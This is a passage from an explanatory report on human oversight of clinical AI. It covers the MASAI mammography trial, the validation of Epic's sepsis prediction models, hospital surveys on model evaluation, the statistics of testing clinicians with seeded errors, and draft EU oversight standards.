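Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, and the adjusted difference was not significant. The check cost about four cents per patient and did not lengthen the median consultation of 11 minutes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of the same tool, reports that clinicians lost confidence in it when its advice did not fit the case, and then ignored much of its good advice.

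### How MASAI changed the number of readers

The MASAI trial used software called Transpara to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 105,934 Swedish women entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. For the other half, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total.

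The procedure was only partly judgement-first, because radiologists in the AI group could see the score from the start, while the software's marks stayed hidden until the end of the reading. The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists more watchful with high-risk examinations and less likely to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. About 1% of examinations carried an extra flag, and the researchers told radiologists to recall the women in these cases unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

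| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The last row comes from the final results, published in January 2026. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

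The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result meets that standard. It does not establish that AI lowers the rate, because the interval includes increases of up to 18%. Screening found 80.5% of all the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

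The trial's most useful finding for oversight is that a screening programme could remove the second reader from most examinations without a large increase in missed cancers. Requiring two human checks of every output would have added about 48,000 readings without any sign of better results. Readers could spend the time saved on the cases where they are most likely to find a mistake. The trial also had a working fallback: when the software failed to process 342 examinations, the women received standard reading.

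The radiologists often overrode the software. Although instructed to recall women with the extra flag, they recalled only 38.9% of them, setting aside about 400 of the software's 655 strongest warnings. Hernström and colleagues credit such decisions with keeping false alarms low.

But MASAI does not give a catch rate, which would require knowing how many of those 400 women had cancer and how many cancers the single readers found or missed in low-score examinations. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the visible score, the delayed marks and the number of readers, because it introduced them together. All 16 radiologists worked in one region of Sweden with one product, and most read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

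The German study provides rare data on examinations that software has declared normal, because radiologists still read them all. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged normal and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Across the whole AI group, they found one for every seven recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than standard reading and recalled 15% fewer women.

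In the comparison group, where no radiologist could see the software's "normal" tag, readers found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations it had rated normal. That is nearly twice the rate in the AI group, where they found 20 among 154,891. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, so the difference may mean nothing. But it is also what we would expect if the word "normal" made readers less watchful.

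### Comparing the designs

Of these designs, only confidence signals and checkable evidence give the clinician new information about whether an output deserves her trust. The others can improve her decision without adding to her knowledge of the model. The table matches each design with the legal ability it most directly supports. These abilities come from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act unless the table lists another law.

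| Design | Legal ability it supports | Evidence that it helps catch the model's errors | Cost | What it improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | Overriding an output; meaningful involvement in Britain | Weak: no benefit as the AI failed in the heart-sound experiment | About a minute per written case; a full reading for a scan | Decision only |
| Forced pause or reason | Remaining aware of automation bias | Mixed: worked in an early experiment, failed in psychiatric risk decisions | Extra effort on every case, and frustration | Decision only |
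| Alert on disagreement | None directly, because it corrects the clinician and not the model | None for the model's errors; good observational evidence for the radiologist's | About a minute on 0.9% of mammograms | Decision only |
| Confidence signal | Interpreting an output correctly | Limited: clinicians may follow the signal instead of judging the output | Seconds to read, plus extra checks | Understanding of reliability, if the signal is accurate |
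| Abstention | Deciding not to use an output | Mixed: in one trial, clinicians gave fewer unneeded treatments than when they saw wrong predictions, but missed more needed ones than without AI | Full clinician time on each withheld case | Decision only |
| Checkable evidence | Reviewing the basis of a recommendation under American law | Mixed: helps when checking is quick, but apparent support can mislead | Time to open and read the evidence | Understanding of the case for an answer |
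| Second reader | Detecting and overriding wrong outputs | Strong for breast screening as a whole; indirect for the model's errors | Another reader's time, which MASAI reduced by using two readers selectively | Decision only |

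## How hospitals can monitor the model and test the oversight

A hospital that adopts one of these designs still has to test whether it works with its own staff, patients and software, by checking both the model and the people who oversee it.

### What only pooled records reveal

Software may make most of its errors in particular groups of patients, such as women who have had surgery. A hospital network that pools several years of readings can find such groups and detect a gradual decline in accuracy that no single radiologist would notice. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a sepsis algorithm whose predictive value fell significantly because the pandemic changed the mix of patients.

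Some variation in performance is normal, however. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose area under the curve (AUC) stayed at about 0.70 for 19 weeks after deployment, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. A hospital that looked only at the worst few weeks might have abandoned the model even though its performance was not declining.

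Hospitals can also use override records to look for weak oversight. Suppose the day staff in an emergency department reject 3% of a triage program's rankings and the night staff reject 0.3%. The figures do not show which group is right, but night patients are unlikely to be that much easier to rank. The hospital should check whether the night staff have time to assess the rankings.

### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

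Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, a test of the model on patients who were not in the data used to develop it.

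The researchers also found that the model's alerts rarely gave doctors new information. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study's conclusions and argued that doctors might otherwise have missed those 183 patients. Flagging these patients was a real benefit, but staff had to work through many false alerts to get it.

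Epic's own figures were better partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to show when sepsis began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics for a patient usually suspect an infection already, so the model could look accurate by flagging the same patient.

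A hospital can make the same mistake when it tests a model on its own records. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, where the model appeared accurate if researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. A fair test counts only predictions made before clinicians acted.

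Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external validation AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the software sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

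Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version combines many decision trees, learns from each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. To compare the systems, the researchers set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

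| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. It also remained fairly accurate, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

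The last column matters for patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all sepsis cases. Nurses there who assumed the software covered every new arrival would be wrong about the patients who became ill soonest.

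### From local validation to switching off

Local validation means testing a model on the hospital's own patients before relying on it. The hospital checks the model's accuracy overall and for different groups, then chooses an alert threshold. The table shows why it should not use another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have missed more of Michigan's sepsis cases. Developers' figures are not a safe substitute for local validation either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several Epic models performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than the company had reported.

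The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its outputs. This shows whether the model works with live data, which may arrive late or incomplete. It also keeps the model from influencing the results used to judge it. Once doctors can see alerts, they may respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used depends partly on those orders. An alert could therefore help turn a doubtful case into a recorded case of sepsis.

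Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. Instead, the old version ran silently after the new one took over. A silent trial cannot test overseers, because they see nothing to accept or reject. But the hospital can collect the model's real mistakes during the trial and later use them to test overseers.

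After launch, the hospital should keep tracking how many alerts are right, how many cases the model misses, how these figures differ between groups of patients, and how clinicians respond to alerts. The number of cases limits how precisely it can measure these figures. The analysis included 1,850 sepsis cases from about a year at MetroHealth, enough to measure the share the model caught to within about two percentage points. A small hospital with 30 cases could measure it only to within about 18 points, so it could easily miss a drop from 60% to 45%. Small hospitals therefore need to pool their results with those of other hospitals.

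Finally, someone must be able to switch the model off. Ideally, the hospital agrees in advance on what level of performance would trigger this, who decides, and how staff will work without the model. Otherwise it may keep using a poor model because its routines depend on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the original sepsis model, according to figures that Epic gave Wong and colleagues. Another 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, used the new one. Some of those that kept the original may have found that it worked well enough for their patients, but they could only have known this by testing it locally.

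### Which hospitals check their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from ONC, the US government's health information technology office, gives the most detailed figures. In 2024, 71% of the hospitals surveyed used predictive models connected to their electronic records. The table shows how many of those hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models on local data.

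| What the hospital evaluated | All users | Members of hospital systems | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 76% | 41% |
| Bias between groups of patients | 57% | 62% | 31% |
| Performance after launch | 58% | 62% | 38% |

These figures are up from 2023, when 63% of users had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models and 44% had checked for bias. But about half of the hospitals contacted did not respond to the 2024 survey, and those that did reported on their own work. The survey also does not show how rigorous the checks were or whether anyone tested the clinicians.

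Rural hospitals and critical access hospitals (small, remote ones) also lag behind. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* identifies a lack of good data, small numbers of patients and a shortage of data scientists as common obstacles. Money may also affect a hospital's ability to evaluate its models, according to Healthcare Dive's report on an analysis of the 2023 survey. The hospitals least able to evaluate a model may therefore depend most on clinicians to notice its mistakes.

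Hospitals have since adopted generative AI faster than these surveys can track its evaluation. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. Its most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations. Checking such notes is harder than checking a risk score, because someone has to compare the text with what the doctor and patient said.

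A more recent survey provides encouraging but weak evidence. UPMC Enterprises (2026) reports that 92% of health systems evaluate outside AI tools before using them. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* adds that this figure comes from only 25 executives, and that their methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification in June 2026 that covers monitoring and validation, but HIT Consultant notes that it is voluntary.

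### Making institutions responsible

Green wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to provide a justification and evidence. The public would then have to be able to review them, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after winning approval through a democratic process. A hospital could adapt this by requiring managers to present test results to a board that includes patients before they buy a model.

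Johann Laux has proposed a different approach, based on the idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. For example, they limit officials' terms and let courts review their decisions in case officials behave badly. Laux would treat human overseers with similar caution, using six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

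A hospital could apply the principle of periodical mandates by rotating overseers before they get used to agreeing with the software. It could apply collective decisions by having a panel review difficult overrides, and limited competence by ensuring that the department that chose the model does not also judge its performance. Under the other principles, overseers would have to give reasons, patients would need a way to challenge decisions, and the hospital would have to publish its results.

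Both proposals place the burden on the party that controls staffing, purchasing and data. But public approval takes time, and a panel cannot meet for every urgent patient. Managers who have spent millions on a system also have reasons to interpret its results generously. Green's requirement for evidence before adoption would help, because it is easier to reject a system before buying it.

Under current law, a hospital that adopted either proposal would still need individual overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight by "natural persons", and a monitoring team consists of natural persons, so a hospital can reasonably have it detect anomalies. But someone must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in a particular situation, and a committee that meets once a month cannot do that in time for a patient who is waiting.

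Most American state laws on insurers require a person to review each denial, so they leave less room for relying on periodic audits. In Britain, a quarterly audit would not count as meaningful involvement in the decision about a particular patient, but it could provide evidence that the clinician's involvement was meaningful.

### Testing the overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether human oversight meets legal requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work for a set period and count how many wrong outputs they detect and correct.

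A checklist takes little time or money, but oversight that does not work can still pass it. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that experiments need specialist staff, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that a software update or a change of personnel may require a new test. They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That seems too lenient for clinical AI, because a hospital can tick every box and still not know what share of the model's errors its clinicians catch.

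Device makers already do some user testing. The international usability standard for medical devices, IEC 62366-1, calls for a final evaluation in which people like the intended users carry out tasks where mistakes could cause harm. The FDA's 2016 human factors guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. A maker could include wrong outputs in these tasks and record which participants accept them.

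A usability test with fifteen participants is enough to reveal common problems with a screen, but in about one test in five, none of them would encounter a problem that affects one user in ten. Participants are also rested, know they are being watched, and may work at a slower pace than hospital staff. Usability testing can therefore show that a product is hard to oversee, but not that a particular hospital oversees it well.

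Time stamps in the hospital's own records can show whether approvals are impossibly fast and whether clinicians speed up late in a shift. An audit provides more information, because independent experts re-examine a sample of cases and decide whether the model and the clinician were right.

What auditors can learn about a clinician's oversight depends on which cases they review. Suppose a clinician reviews 5,000 outputs a year, of which 50 are wrong. She corrects 40 of those and wrongly overrides 25 correct outputs. If auditors examine all 65 overrides, they will learn that 40 helped and 25 did harm. But they will not learn what share of the errors she caught, because the ten she missed are among the 4,935 outputs she accepted. A random sample of 500 accepted outputs would contain only about one missed error.

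### The arithmetic of seeded errors

A hospital can test whether overseers notice errors by deliberately inserting wrong outputs, called seeded errors, under safeguards. It knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so it doesn't need to search for errors the clinician missed.

To estimate a catch rate c to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about this many wrong outputs:

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / d²

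For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 wrong outputs. A clinician who reviews 20 outputs a day from a model that is wrong 1% of the time sees one wrong output every five working days on average. She would need about 310 working days, well over a year, to see 62 by chance, and the supplier may have updated the model by then.

Suppose the hospital seeds 50 errors instead and she catches 40. Her measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. That is good evidence that she catches more than half of such errors, but it does not establish that she catches at least three-quarters. The estimate is also too imprecise for ranking staff. If a colleague caught 35 of the 50, the ten-point difference could easily be due to chance. Pooling clinicians' results gives a more precise estimate for a department.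 If ten clinicians together caught 80 of 100 seeded errors, the interval would be about 71% to 87%, or wider if some clinicians were much better than others.

If the hospital replaced one of her 20 outputs each day with a seeded error, the test would take ten weeks, but about 6% of the outputs she saw would be wrong instead of 1%. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so she would probably do better than usual. Seeding one error a week would keep the share of wrong outputs near 2%, but the test would take about a year.

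The hospital must also measure false overrides, or it will reward clinicians who reject everything. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, an overseer who catches 80% of its errors causes as many errors as she prevents when she wrongly overrides about 0.8% of correct outputs. If auditors check 1,000 correct outputs and find eight false overrides, the 95% interval for her false override rate runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%, so they still cannot tell whether her reviews prevent more errors than they cause. Testing overseers of very accurate models therefore requires either a great many cases or results from a whole department.

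### Protecting patients during the tests

Seeding errors in live care could harm patients. If a hospital lowered a real patient's sepsis score and the nurse believed it, the patient could be treated late. The hospital could arrange for a colleague to step in, but then the patient's safety would depend on that colleague being alert.

Testing clinicians with old cases is much safer. When Evans and colleagues tested radiologists with old mammograms, a missed cancer could not hurt anyone because doctors had already diagnosed the patient. A hospital can likewise show clinicians old cases with incorrect software outputs, as long as it keeps the test cases out of patients' records and cancels any recall letters. It should mix in old cases with correct outputs, so that clinicians cannot guess that an output is wrong just because the case is unfamiliar. A test with 50 of each would take a clinician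 who reviews 20 cases a day about five working days, which she could otherwise spend on patients.

The hospital should also protect staff by telling them that tests will happen, but not when, and explaining how it will use the results. If managers punish individuals for missed errors, clinicians may protect themselves by overriding sound advice more often. An ethics committee or another independent group should approve the plan and be able to stop it. Quick feedback helps clinicians learn from their mistakes. Hospitals could follow the example of airports, where some baggage scanners add images of fake weapons to X-rays and show the screener right afterwards whether she missed one.

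Even with these precautions, a clinician who sees a strange output may assume it is a test and take it less seriously. For this reason, and because nurses cannot examine a fictional patient at the bedside, simulation is better for emergencies and ward alerts. Festor's mock intensive-care ward shows that researchers can present dangerous advice without risk to anyone.

Simulation probably overstates how well overseers perform, since the radiologists in Evans's study missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than during normal work. A poor result in simulation is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. A sensible hospital would use simulation to reject bad oversight arrangements, then use old cases and audits to check the ones it adopts.

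### What Europe's technical standards ask for

Technical standards could turn such tests from good practice into an expectation for providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate the AI Act's legal requirements into technical specifications that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard, but because of the cost, they doubt that European legislators and standards bodies will require it for every high-risk system.

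The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards organisation, published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", separate from the clause on awareness. This suggests that the drafters expect providers to do more than put a warning in the manual. But the heading alone does not show whether a provider must measure a catch rate, recruit clinicians for the test or reach a particular score.

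The draft also has separate headings for retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. This supports the view that a hospital can divide oversight between the clinician at the bedside and a team that studies results later. Other headings cover overload and measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as not specific to any sector and mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. The draft may therefore contain little guidance on how many mammograms a radiologist can safely review.

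CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the European standards bodies can skip the final vote on a delayed AI standard if the public consultation has a positive outcome. They would then address the comments in the next version, so critics may have to wait for changes. If the clause on testing is vague, it could stay vague in the first published standard.

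Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that another AI standard, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its quality management, which an auditor can check largely from documents. An auditor would find it much harder to check from documents whether a tired clinician will notice a wrong output.
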